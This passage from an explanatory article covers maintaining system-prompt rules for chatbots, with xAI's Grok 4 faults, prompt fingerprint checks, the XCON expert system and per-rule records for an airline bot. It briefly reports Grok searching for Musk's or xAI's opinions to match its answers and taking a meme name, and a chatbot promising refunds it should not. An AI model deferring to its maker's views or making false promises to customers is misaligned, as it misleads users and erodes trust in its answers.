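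Further faults appeared within days in Grok 4, the next version. Willison (2025) records xAI's account of them, published on 15 July. Grok had no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the internet and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When a user asked what it thought, it searched for the opinions of xAI or Musk to match its answer to theirs. The earlier failure led directly to the first of these faults, because Grok's searches found the publicity about it.

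xAI again corrected the prompt. One new line required responses to come from Grok's independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching in such cases. The company later added "even when asked". Read literally, the second rule would also stop Grok from looking up news reports when a user asks what it did on 8 July, which is a reasonable question about its behaviour.

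The review that xAI promised in May would not necessarily have prevented the July failure, because nobody had to write or edit an instruction. The old text still existed, and a code update put it back into use. A developer can guard against this by deleting retired rules from the live system and checking the prompt that the model actually receives. Software can calculate a fingerprint of the approved text, a short code that changes if the text does, and compare it with the text it is about to send:

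`if fingerprint(fixed_prompt) != approved_fingerprint: stop_and_alert()`

This check is an ordinary if-statement and can reliably detect an unapproved prompt, as long as every route to the model goes through it and nobody can change the approved fingerprint without a review. It does not test whether the approved prompt is good.

### Many rules and learned models

Large collections of rules were hard to maintain long before language models. In the 1980s the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON, a program made of if-then rules, to configure the computers it sold. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. The system still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. To make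 maintenance easier, Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and was writing XCON's successor in it.

XCON's rules were hard to maintain because there were so many and they had to change so often, presumably in large part because Digital kept changing its products. Hidden weights and probabilities cannot explain the difficulty, since every rule was readable and a computer executed it exactly. Even if a language model followed every rule exactly, the airline would still have the same kind of work to do whenever it changed its fares.

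Learned models add their own problems. Software engineers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. Sculley et al. argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that quick successes with machine learning commonly lead to massive maintenance costs. One of their reasons is entanglement, which they summarise as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned system combines all its inputs, so adding or removing one can change how much weight the others receive.

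The paper predates today's chatbots, but overlapping gradients in training are a clear case of entanglement. The slogan is probably too strong for prompts, since rules on unrelated subjects seem to affect each other little, but it is still a good default assumption until a developer has tested a change.

| Cost at the airline | Where it mainly comes from |
|---|---|
| Rewriting rules when fares or laws change | The business, with or without a language model |
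| Comparing an 81st rule with the other 80 | The number of rules |
| Working out why an old rule exists | The number of rules, and changes of staff |
| Paying for tokens with every request | The learned model, multiplied by the number of rules |
| Running thousands of trials to find a small side effect | The learned model |
| Reviewing rules that nobody has edited | The learned model, because a new version may respond to them differently |

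Moving the refund check into code removes most of the last three costs for that check. The first three remain, as XCON's maintainers found.

### A record for each rule

*A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists untested changes and prompts buried in program code among the common defects that make prompts hard to maintain. The airline can avoid much of this trouble by keeping a short record for every rule. The table shows the records for the refund rule and for an invented hot fix that tells the chatbot not to thank customers for their patience in its first reply.

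| Entry | Refund rule | Hot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The chatbot promised refunds on used tickets, and the airline may have to honour such promises | The current model thanks customers for waiting before they have waited |
| Trigger | Any reply about whether a customer will get money back | The first reply in a conversation |
| Test | Late requests, cancelled flights and general questions about refunds | 300 different opening messages |
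| Owner | The refunds manager, with a named developer | The chatbot's developer |
| Removal condition | The airline changes its policy, or code answers every refund question | A new model produces no such thanks in the 300 tests without the rule |

The removal conditions differ because the two rules exist for different reasons. The hot fix makes up for a weakness in one model, and a better model may not need it. No model, however capable, can work out the airline's refund policy for itself, so the airline has to keep supplying it. Anthropic similarly recommends using skills mainly for knowledge and preferences specific to the team or product.

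If none of 300 independent replies contains the fault, its true rate is probably below 1%. That is enough evidence to remove the hot fix for misplaced thanks, but far too little to remove a rule against paying refunds twice, which the airline should enforce in code anyway.

An owner should be someone who will hear about changes to the model. Kim notes that suppliers e-mail retirement notices to the account that created the access key, which may belong to a contractor. Several developers in his study learned that a model had been retired when their requests began to fail. If the owner leaves the airline, the record should pass to a successor the same day.

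When a new model arrives, the airline can switch off all its hot fixes at once in a test copy and run every test. It then restores the rules whose faults have come back and runs the tests again. If it instead deleted rules one at a time, two rules that cover the same fault would each look unnecessary while the other was still there. Policies such as the refund rule stay in place throughout, though the staff may need to reword them for the new model.

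The airline should keep the test for a deleted rule, because the fault may return in a later model. Claude Code 2.0 dropped a ban on adding comments to code in September 2025. Anthropic's article of July 2026 quotes a differently worded ban on comments that the company had since removed. Neither source dates the second ban, but if it was added after the first was dropped, Anthropic had to write the rule twice.
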